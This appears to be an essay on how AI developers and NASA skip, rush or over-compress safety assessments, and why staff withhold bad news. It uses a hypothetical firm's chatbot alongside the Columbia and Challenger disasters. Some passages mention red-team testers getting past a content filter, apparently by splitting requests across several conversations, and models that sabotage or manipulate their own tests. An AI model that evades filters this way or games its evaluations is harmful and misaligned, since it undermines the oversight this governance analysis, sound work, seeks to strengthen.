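People can disagree about how new a use is. ChatGPT gave the public a chat interface to a type of model that developers could already use, so its creators might have seen its 2022 release as a modest step. But Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. Her complaint was about communication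 and does not show that OpenAI had skipped any tests, but a board cannot request an assessment of a launch it does not know about.

Launches can also fall outside a company's rules when a partner runs them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the safety policy. This review is a good time to agree on who must assess what, because the partner may not have the model yet. Once it does, the developer has to rely on the partner to keep to the agreement, or on some way to cut off access.

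### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft formerly had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance or the users' knowledge, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

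In an earlier article, *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai described evidence that Microsoft had tried out its Bing chatbot in India in late 2022 and run into serious problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had drawn attention to this evidence. It supports the claim that a test took place, but does not show whether the board had approved the test.

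If the New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI knew enough to object, so probably not everyone had forgotten about the review. Perhaps someone at Microsoft thought that a release needed the board's approval and that a trial was not a release. That reasoning has some logic, since companies run trials to find out whether a product is ready. But the people in India were ordinary users who had not agreed to take part, and a fault in the model could have harmed them just as it could have harmed users after the official launch. The trial was a deployment under the broad definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which includes releasing a system to certain users.

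The rules have changed since that episode. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model as new as GPT-4 was then would need a Capabilities Report and a review by the Safety Advisory Group before OpenAI released it. It is less clear that these requirements would apply if a partner ran the test. Microsoft's framework should prevent a test with no review at all, but its executives could follow the framework and still go ahead against OpenAI's advice, unless a contract gave OpenAI a veto.

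### Murati's testimony about a legal exemption

In the other known episode, a review nearly didn't happen. On 6 May 2026, a federal court in Oakland heard a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Murati testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Harrison Dupré (2026), citing The Verge's court report, writes in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

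Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) describes how Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's head of legal affairs, and found that their versions differed. She then had the model reviewed.

Her account deserves some weight because she gave it under oath and said she had compared the two versions with Kwon. However, she runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI, so she has an interest in OpenAI's reputation. Still, The Standard notes that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors who had removed him for a fuller justification, so a simple grudge is not a very convincing explanation for her account. Her broader complaint was that Altman told different people opposite things.

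Even if Murati's account is entirely accurate, it does not prove that Altman meant to deceive her. He might have taken a lawyer's tentative remark for a ruling, or remembered a conversation about a different product. When Altman testified the following week, Musk's lawyers used Murati's evidence to attack his credibility. He answered, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI argued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company. Neither reported reply addresses what the lawyers had decided about the model, so neither helps to establish whether Altman was deceiving Murati or was mistaken.

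Whatever Altman intended, Murati learned of the exemption second-hand, from him rather than from the legal department. If the legal department had been required to record any exemption in a dated note with a name on it, she could have checked for the note and known from its absence that there was no exemption. Instead, the review depended on her being senior and suspicious enough to question what the chief executive had told her.

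The legal department was also an odd place to decide whether a version needed a review. A lawyer can work out whether OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required the board to review a particular version, but whether that version is dangerous enough to need a review is a technical question. If a lawyer says the agreement doesn't require a review, people can easily take that to mean the version is safe enough to go without one.

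OpenAI has since changed its rules so that the decision no longer rests with the lawyers. By May 2024 the company was saying publicly that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed capability reports before deployment, as two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a letter to Altman. Under the 2025 framework, the group would decide whether a version like GPT-4 Turbo was covered if there was any doubt, and an executive in Murati's position could ask it directly. However, the framework also allows the leadership to decide without the group's participation. A chief executive who wanted to deploy quickly would therefore not need a legal exemption, but he would have to bypass the group on his own authority, so it would at least be clear who was responsible.

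### Shortened tests and late reports

An assessment can also go ahead with too little time to find anything. OpenAI faced this risk with GPT-4o in 2024. A company representative told reporters, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that he had realised the testing schedule would be tight. In April he agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Murati: if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group what to expect.

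The fallback plan was a good idea because an executive who can launch something on the planned date, whatever the test results, has less reason to hope that the tests find no problems. But the plan protected users only against dangers that the testers could find in the time they had. Rehearsals help with tests that people have already designed, but much less when a tester sees something strange on the last afternoon and needs another week to work out what it means.

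In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers were worried the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This could well be true of many tests, and there is no benefit in spending a week on a test that a computer can run in an hour. The saving is doubtful for tests that depend on human ingenuity. With another fortnight, Larkfield's testers might have found a way to get past the filter every time.

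Two other models were released that spring without a published assessment at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, some weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental and that it had already run safety tests. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, for which it had published a system card.

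Either company may have assessed its model carefully without publishing a card. But both explanations for the missing cards depended on a label the developer had chosen. "Experimental" described Google's plans for the model and made little difference to the people already using it. OpenAI's reason was better, because a thorough assessment of a stronger model may well cover the dangerous capabilities of a weaker one. It would not cover the weaker model's safeguards, though, which might be easier to get past.

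Rules based on launches can also fail to cover testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during an evaluation. A company that requests an assessment only when it plans a release will have none for the weeks when its staff test the model's most dangerous skills, sometimes with the safeguards switched off.

### Who may declare that no assessment is needed

The launch team knows best what has changed since the last assessment, but it also has the most to gain from an exemption. It could describe the change and let someone who is not responsible for the launch date decide whether a new assessment is needed. The natural choice would be the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic and the Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI.

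There is a good case for making an assessment easier to request than to waive, because skipping one could leave a serious danger undiscovered, whereas an unnecessary one takes some days of specialists' time and perhaps causes a delay. Larkfield might let any member of the safety team request an assessment but let only the head of the team grant an exemption. A cautious or disgruntled employee could then hold up every minor update. Larkfield could limit these delays by answering each request promptly in writing and carrying out a full study only if the answer was unconvincing.

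Neither company's published rules clearly require a written exemption when a model skips assessment. Anthropic's rules on Risk Reports and governance don't require anyone to record a conclusion that a new model is not significantly more capable. OpenAI commits to documenting its advisory group's decisions, but there may be nothing to document if the launch team never sends the question to the group. Without a record, an investigator would struggle after an accident to tell whether someone had deliberately exempted the model or everyone had forgotten to consider it.

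A useful record could be very short. For Plover 1.1, the head of Larkfield's safety team might write that she is relying on the assessment of the original version, that the customers and the filter are unchanged, and that the new version completed the same number of simulated break-ins. She would add her name, the date and the changes that would end the exemption. Writing the record would be useful even if nobody read it, because she would have to run the test to make the claim about break-ins truthfully, and would discover that the number had risen from 11 to 16.

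Dozens of such notes a month would soon become a formality, and people would copy the text from one update to the next. Exempting whole categories would reduce the number. Anthropic suggests in its recommendations for the industry that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. Larkfield could, for example, exempt all changes to Plover's menus and colours. It should define the categories before it has a particular launch in mind, because otherwise somebody may be tempted to define one so that it exempts that launch.

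Staff would also need to know about an exemption to challenge it through Anthropic's reporting process, which lets employees report suspected breaches of the company's policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic commits to investigating these reports promptly and documenting its findings.

The company also has to choose what happens when nobody decides whether to request an assessment. It could extend the principle behind OpenAI's Control Room from research to releases, with software that blocks the release of a new version until somebody has filed an assessment or a signed exemption. If everyone forgot, the launch would be late, and the product manager would have a strong reason to find out why.

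## What is lost when findings are summarised

Someone has to shorten the assessment. Larkfield's head of safety cut forty pages to one, and she did it well because she kept both the 4 per cent and the 87 per cent figures. A hurried summary could have been entirely accurate and still led the chief executive to release Plover to everyone.

### From forty pages to one line

Suppose the full study reports that testers got past the filter in 4 out of 100 attempts. They had two days, wrote every request in English and did not try spreading a request over several conversations, which one tester suspects would usually work. The study's introduction might reduce this to "the filter stopped 96 per cent of attempts, though some methods remain untested". Without anyone lying, each person then shortens the sentence further, to "filter stops 96 per cent" on the product manager's page and "filter effective"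 on the slide for the launch meeting.

Summaries often drop the margin of error first, because the sentence still makes sense without it. If the 100 attempts were a fair sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. An attacker who tries fifty times would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of getting through if the true rate is 1 per cent, and a more than 99 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent. An executive who reads only "4 per cent" can't tell how wide the range is.

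Summaries easily omit untested conditions because there are no figures to report for them. Minority views are hard to include because a summary is supposed to give the conclusion, and a tester who disagrees has reached a different one. There is a case for leaving out her view, since she may be wrong and a summary cannot include every doubt.

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon gave the name "uncertainty absorption" to the process in which people draw a conclusion from a body of evidence and pass on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The recipient can do little to check the conclusion and largely has to trust the sender, who gains influence as a result. This can happen even if nobody is reluctant to report bad news. No large organisation could do without uncertainty absorption, and OpenAI builds it into its procedure by having an advisory group send the leadership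 a recommendation rather than the underlying reports.

### How much survives several handovers

Economists have a simple model of how such losses build up. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used it to explain what limits the size of firms. He defined *a* as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and argued that information also deteriorates on its way up. If each handover preserves a share *a* of what matters, the share that survives *n* handovers is

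*a* × *a* × … × *a* = *a*ⁿ

If the share of a message that survives each handover, *a*, is 0.9, then 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, remains after five handovers. If *a* is 0.8, 33 per cent remains. Williamson counted levels instead of handovers, so his exponent is *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of levels, and five handovers correspond to a firm with six levels. The share can differ between handovers. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give an example in which 90 per cent of a message survives the first handover and 95 per cent of that survives the second, which leaves 85.5 per cent.

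Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage one after another. Names and numbers were rarely passed on intact through more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. When eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, the result was recognisably a cat. The participants often believed they had passed on everything important. Managers, unlike Bartlett's participants, can attach the original document, so the experiments probably exaggerate the losses in a company that works from written reports.

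The formula illustrates the risk of long chains, but it is a poor way to estimate how much a chief executive knows. It assumes that each manager loses 10 per cent of whatever is left, when in practice managers tend to cut the same things. If caveats make up 10 per cent of the content and all five managers cut only those, 90 per cent of the content survives instead of 59, but the executive receives no caveats. The formula also gives trivial and serious losses the same weight. The 87 per cent figure takes up one line of Larkfield's forty pages, but the rest is misleading without it.

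Good summaries also remove noise. Larkfield's chief executive doesn't need to know how the testers configured the simulated network.

Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could prevent the errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. This is true of copies, but a superior does not have to rely on them. Larkfield's chief executive, for example, telephoned the head of safety and got information that was not on the page.

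Companies can also remove levels from the reporting chain or make each handover more reliable. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used simulations of hierarchies with 3 to 11 levels to compare mentoring, closer ties between superiors and subordinates, and a second hierarchy alongside the first. The number of levels alone makes a large difference in Williamson's model. If each handover preserves 90 per cent, 81 per cent survives in a firm with 3 levels and 35 per cent in one with 11.

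### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, it broke up and all seven astronauts died. According to the investigators' scenario, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Near Proof of Shuttle’s Fatal Flaw* (2003), the foam struck the wing's leading edge, and superheated gases later melted the structure inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs, often from emails, what NASA's engineers and managers knew between launch and re-entry.

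Engineers reviewing film of the launch noticed the strike the next day. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because its lens had been badly maintained. That Friday afternoon, before any analysis had begun, shuttle managers judged that the strike was not a safety problem and that nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend. Engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, worked on it anyway.

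To assess the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia, Boeing engineers used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. In tests, Crater had tended to predict more damage than occurred, so engineers regarded it as conservative. But those tests had used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The larger of the Boeing engineers' estimates of the foam's size was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much, and the accident investigation board later put the figure at about 400 times. Nobody knew how accurate Crater was at that size. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult his more experienced colleagues in California.

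Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which could have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in the tests and did not account for the tile's stronger lower layer. Both reasons were sensible for small debris, but this piece was hundreds of times larger, and there was little reason to assume that Crater would still overestimate the damage.

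The leading edge has panels of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, for which the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. Under this formula, debris hitting a panel at more than 15 degrees would go through. Only one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel, at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that it would not penetrate even then, because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgement, but nobody analysed it further. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the assumptions and uncertainty behind this work were never fully presented to the managers.

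### Three requests for photographs

The engineers knew that their calculations depended on where the foam had hit, and they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. On the second day of the flight, Bob Page, who chaired the group that had spotted the strike, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, for pictures. On the sixth day, Bob White, a contractor's manager, raised the matter with Lambert Austin, who ran the shuttle's systems integration office. Austin then telephoned the Defense Department but described his call as information-gathering.

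The third request came from the team analysing the damage. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote to engineering managers that without better images the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". He asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Because he sent the email through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, shuttle managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

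On 22 January Hale asked the military to start planning, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. She had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they said they knew of none. She never asked the team analysing the strike, although she had reason to think it was the most likely source. She has since said publicly that she did not know the team wanted images.

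"Requirement" had a formal definition at NASA, and the engineers' doubts did not meet it. To show that they needed the photographs, they first had to show that the wing might be badly damaged, which they could not do without the photographs. Ham also worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its science experiments. Other managers doubted that the images would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph.

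### What the managers understood

The managers knew by 21 January that foam had hit the left wing, roughly how large the piece was and that engineers were still assessing the strike. Ham told that day's meeting that "there is not much we can do about it". The managers also relied on Calvin Schomburg, whom they considered an expert on the shuttle's heat protection. He expected damage to a few tiles, which NASA could repair after landing. His expertise did not extend to the carbon panels, but the managers did not clearly distinguish the panels from the tiles and applied his reassuring opinion about tiles to the whole wing.

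Some of the uncertainty did reach Ham. About an hour after the cancellation, she asked Austin whether foam was so light that it could never endanger the shuttle. His reply that afternoon began with "NO". He listed the carbon panels among the critical areas and warned that his office's map of possible impacts relied on an assumption about the foam that NASA could not verify until after landing. Ham had therefore been told plainly that foam could destroy a shuttle, but apparently nobody told her as plainly that this piece was far outside the range of the tests behind the damage estimate.

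Another exchange suggests what Ham might have made of the full analysis. After the 21 January meeting, she read NASA's argument for continuing to fly after foam came off during an October 2002 launch. Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, had forwarded it with the comment "it kinda says that it will probably be all right". Ham told her boss that the rationale "was lousy then and still is", although she had attended the review that accepted it. Reading the evidence evidently showed her a weakness that was not apparent from the conclusion, but she was thinking mainly about the next launch rather than the astronauts already in orbit.

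### The slide

The team presented its findings to the engineering support room using slides from Boeing. The briefing took 40 minutes, even though the team had already shortened it considerably. The Mission Management Team then heard a three-minute version.

A famous slide about the foam that struck the space shuttle Columbia was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". At the very bottom, under several levels of bullet points, it gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information. He noted that "conservatism" referred to the choice of models, not to the predicted damage, and suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. He also noted that the slide used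 "significant" or "significantly" five times with different meanings, once to describe enough damage to kill everyone on board.

His reading persuasively explains how the slide misled people. The engineers disclosed the most important limitation of their work in the last line, and it was a reason to disregard the title. But a manager in a hurry would take the title as the finding and the last line as a technical detail. The board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. It also complained that NASA officials kept giving its investigators slides instead of technical reports.

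The slide is less convincing as an explanation of the accident. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* notes that not everyone agrees with Tufte's analysis, and the dates are a good reason for doubt. Managers were expecting the team's results on 24 January, two days after Ham had stopped the request for photographs. A better slide might have persuaded her to revive the request, but the slide did not cause the cancellation. It was also about tiles, while the fatal damage was to the leading edge. The most serious error about the leading edge was the engineers' own judgement that foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees would not go through it. A well-written technical report would have passed that mistake on to managers too, though it might have given a reader enough detail to question it.

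### What a Risk Report has to condense

AI companies also have a lot to condense. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to describe the test results and safeguards for every model it covers, and to analyse at least four threats: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by a misaligned system, and automated research. With five models, that could mean twenty judgements, followed by one assessment of the overall risk. The policy does not specify how to combine these judgements. If nineteen of the risks were negligible and one was serious, an average would hide the serious one, so executives need to see which threat determines the overall assessment. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify doing so. This shortens the report but can hide differences between models in the same group.

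Anthropic's July 2026 policy also has headline judgements with caveats beneath them. The company recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and it expects to keep meeting this standard itself. People would probably shorten this forecast about the company to "expected to meet the standard", just as they would shorten a risk rating for one model.

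Anthropic expects to meet the standard but cannot guarantee it, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its headline conclusion for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons is almost the same, but there it gives no guarantee because attackers keep adapting. A one-line summary might reduce both to "expected to meet the standard, no guarantee", even though the caveats call for very different responses. If attackers find a new way past a filter, more testing may reveal it, but if a model can manipulate its tests, more tests of the same kind might only add false reassurance.

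The policy adds that the argument about sabotage may at first depend heavily on what the models cannot do. An executive who reads only that a model meets the standard would not know whether it does so because it has no tendency to sabotage or because it is not yet capable enough, a reason that could stop applying at the next release.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' systems. Without this rule, a summary could easily shorten "adds little risk" to "low risk" before the finding reaches the executive.

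### Sending the reviewers' comments with the report

Anthropic's practice of sending staff comments to the executives along with the report limits uncertainty absorption. A similar rule at NASA might have shown Ham Rocha's email and his colleagues' discomfort about the 21-degree estimate. It would have helped less with Crater, because the engineers themselves did not fully understand how badly the size of the foam undermined their prediction.

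More comments also give the executive more to read. If Larkfield's executive receives sixty comments and fifty are about wording, the one about untested methods could be as easy to miss as the last line of the Boeing slide. Larkfield could ask reviewers to mark the comments that would change the conclusion if correct, and put those first, in the reviewers' own words.

Anthropic's formal external review addresses the problem more directly, because reviewers must say where they disagree with the report's main claims and whether it contains enough information to assess the risks. But the review currently comes late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report by then. The company says it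 will try to move towards completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

A simpler safeguard would be to reserve a few lines of every summary for the most likely way its conclusion could be wrong, and to let the person who most disagrees with the conclusion write them. On Plover's page, the tester could write that nobody tried spreading a request over several conversations, that she expects this to work, and that she could test it in two days.

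## Why staff keep bad news from their superiors

Reserving a few lines of Plover's summary for the person who most disagrees with it works only if that person fills them in honestly. Larkfield's tester might leave the lines blank, or write only that "further testing could be useful" instead of describing her doubt about requests split over several conversations. She might hold back because the launch is a week away, the product manager will be annoyed, and her own manager approved the test plan.

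Several different things could be keeping her quiet, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Discomfort at delivering bad news

People avoid passing on bad news even when they didn't cause it and nobody could punish them for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the "mum effect" in 1970. In their experiment, students heard that another participant should phone home at once about either good or bad news, and then had a chance to tell him. Students with bad news were less likely to mention what kind of news it was, and tended to say only that he should call.

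People may withhold bad news because giving it upsets them, or because they don't want to look callous. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to separate these explanations in 1987 by having participants tell someone how he had done in an intelligence test. Participants hesitated longer before announcing a failure than a success, but only when he could see them, which favours the second explanation. If the same is true in companies, Larkfield's tester would find it easier to put her doubt in writing than to raise it with the product manager sitting opposite.

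Because the researchers decided which students got which kind of news, differences between the students cannot easily explain the result. But a message between strangers is very different from a safety review, and the experiments can't show how strong the effect is among professionals. Security testers, for example, are often proud of finding a flaw in software, so they may be less reluctant to report it. The experiments are probably a better guide to how people withhold bad news, since the students usually delivered a message but left out the unpleasant part.

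### Fear for one's career

At work, the person who receives bad news often also decides the messenger's pay and promotion. In 1962 William Read published a study of 52 pairs of managers and their superiors in three large companies, comparing their accounts of the problems the junior manager faced. The more the junior manager wanted promotion, the less accurately the superior tended to understand those problems, although trust between them weakened the pattern. These managers had real careers at stake, but Read did not assign ambition at random, so the more ambitious ones may have differed in other ways.

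Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four remembered at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important matter with a boss. The most common reason, which 12 people gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Nine mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion.

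Forty interviews are enough to show that these fears exist and how people describe them, but too few to rank the fears. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true share who feared a bad reputation could plausibly be from 18 to 45 per cent, and the share who feared punishment from 12 to 38 per cent. The interviewees were also recalling any occasion in their working lives, so "34 out of 40" does not mean that 85 per cent of safety concerns go unreported.

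### The belief that speaking is useless

Ten of the 40 interviewees said they had kept quiet because speaking up would have made no difference. This is a different problem from fear. Even if Larkfield promised never to punish the tester and kept its promise, she would have little reason to write her few lines if nobody had answered her last three warnings. A reply explaining what the company did about her concern, or why it did nothing, might change her mind.

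An employee who thinks it is futile to repeat an argument her superiors have already rejected five times may be right, and her silence then does the company little harm. It does much more harm when she has new evidence and withholds it because she assumes they will reject that too.

### Deadlines

As a launch approaches, raising a concern becomes more disruptive and there is less time to check it. The tester isn't certain that split requests would work. Two months before the launch, she could have mentioned the idea over coffee and tested it the following week. Now mentioning it may delay the launch, so she wants to be surer before she speaks, but she has no time to test the idea.

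Software projects provide some of the closest evidence, because managers regularly have to report whether work is on schedule. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001) describes a role-playing experiment by H. Jeff Smith, Mark Keil and Gordon Depledge, in which participants read about a project in trouble and said what they would do. When the scenario involved greater damage from a failure, or somebody had behaved improperly, participants were more inclined to think the trouble ought to be reported, and this made them more willing to report it. In a 2004 experiment, Keil, Smith and two colleagues found that willingness to report also depended on the organisation's climate and on how easily the participant could hide the problem.

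Participants in these experiments had no real project, boss or income at stake, so they may have been more willing to report bad news than they would be at work. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the overall level of honesty. In 2007, Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed project managers about their own status reports. The managers said they biased their reports 60 per cent of the time and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which would mean that about 40 per cent of all reports were too optimistic and 20 per cent too pessimistic. These figures come from the managers' own accounts of their past behaviour rather than from observation, and the survey does not show how much of the bias was due to deadlines.

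### Rules that stop a concern at the level that can close it

An employee may also report a concern fully and promptly to the right person, who then closes it. Most organisations need a rule that lets managers settle concerns without passing them up. If the head of testing at Larkfield can resolve a question about the filter, the chief executive should not have to hear about it. The rule becomes a problem when the tester and the head of testing disagree. Once the head of testing has ruled against the tester, the question counts as closed, and the chief executive doesn't hear about the answer or the dispute.

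Under a rule like this, staff can stay silent without being cowardly, because each person has done what the procedure required. This was part of what happened at NASA in January 1986.

### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers, traced the physical cause to one of the two booster rockets. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, and hot gas escaped through a joint.

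NASA approved launches at four levels. At Level IV, contractors such as Thiokol certified their own equipment. Project managers at NASA centres, including Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, formed Level III. Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore headed the final review at Level I.

After an O-ring failed on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a constraint on later launches, so somebody had to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone", but the commission found no mention of the O-rings in several inches of paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews.

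On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that temperatures at the launch site would fall into the low twenties Fahrenheit, around −5°C. They had never flown a booster whose O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C). In a first teleconference at 5:45 p.m., they explained their concerns to Marshall. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, understood them to be recommending a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. He testified that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

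A second teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol now recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

The Marshall managers had a technical reason to doubt that cold was the cause, because gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported their explanation that the data "didn't hold together". The engineers had concentrated on flights with damage and did not present the undamaged ones, which would have made the pattern much clearer. All four flights at 63°F or below had shown O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

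Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delaying the launch. Then the senior manager present, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend going ahead, and none of the engineers took part in the decision.

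When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol announced its new position and Reinartz asked whether anybody disagreed. Nobody in Utah spoke up. Boisjoly had argued for hours, and he later testified that he saw no point in doing more once management had decided. He seems to have stayed silent out of a sense of futility rather than discomfort or fear. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call. The NASA managers told him they would pass on his concerns.

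Reinartz and Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about Thiokol's concern over the O-rings, even when they telephoned him around midnight about the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. Early next morning they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the concern and how they had resolved it. Lucas did not tell the top launch officials either, and said that the "reporting chain" had not required him to.

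Reinartz similarly explained that he saw no clear requirement to involve Level II, because the responsible parties had dealt with the concern and agreed. By his reading of the rules, once Thiokol had reversed its advice, he no longer had a reason to tell anybody that it had advised differently earlier in the evening.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is plausible, since a contractor's written objection is hard to ignore, but it is a guess about what the officials would have done, and after the accident they had strong reasons to agree with it.

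### Structural secrecy or managerial pressure

The most familiar account of the Challenger launch is that managers under pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned fifteen for 1986, and it had already called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of high winds. Thiokol also depended on NASA's business. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

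The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the case for ten years before publishing *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her main aim was to refute this account of calculated wrongdoing. She proposed two other mechanisms.

The first reason is the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. The space shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and approved another flight. The shuttle came back, which seemed to confirm their reasoning. After several rounds, they treated damage that would once have stopped the programme as routine.

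Vaughan's second mechanism is "structural secrecy", which can occur without anyone deliberately hiding information. An organisation divides work among specialists, levels and sites, which exchange information in standard forms. Each group therefore sees only part of what the others know, and has trouble judging how much that part matters. Moore could have read every page of Challenger's readiness reviews without learning that anyone had worried about the O-rings.

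Her account fits the years before the launch well. According to the commission itself, the Level III managers believed there was ample margin to fly with some damage to the rings, so leaving the problem out of the readiness papers need not have been a cover-up. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, accuses the commission of dismissing the testimony of Marshall's staff. It argues that the staff had concluded the joints were safe and had told their superiors so. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who had criticised the design since 1977, told investigators that he felt comfortable phoning anybody. He and his boss had called the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979, so fear evidently hadn't silenced them, but they had lost the argument.

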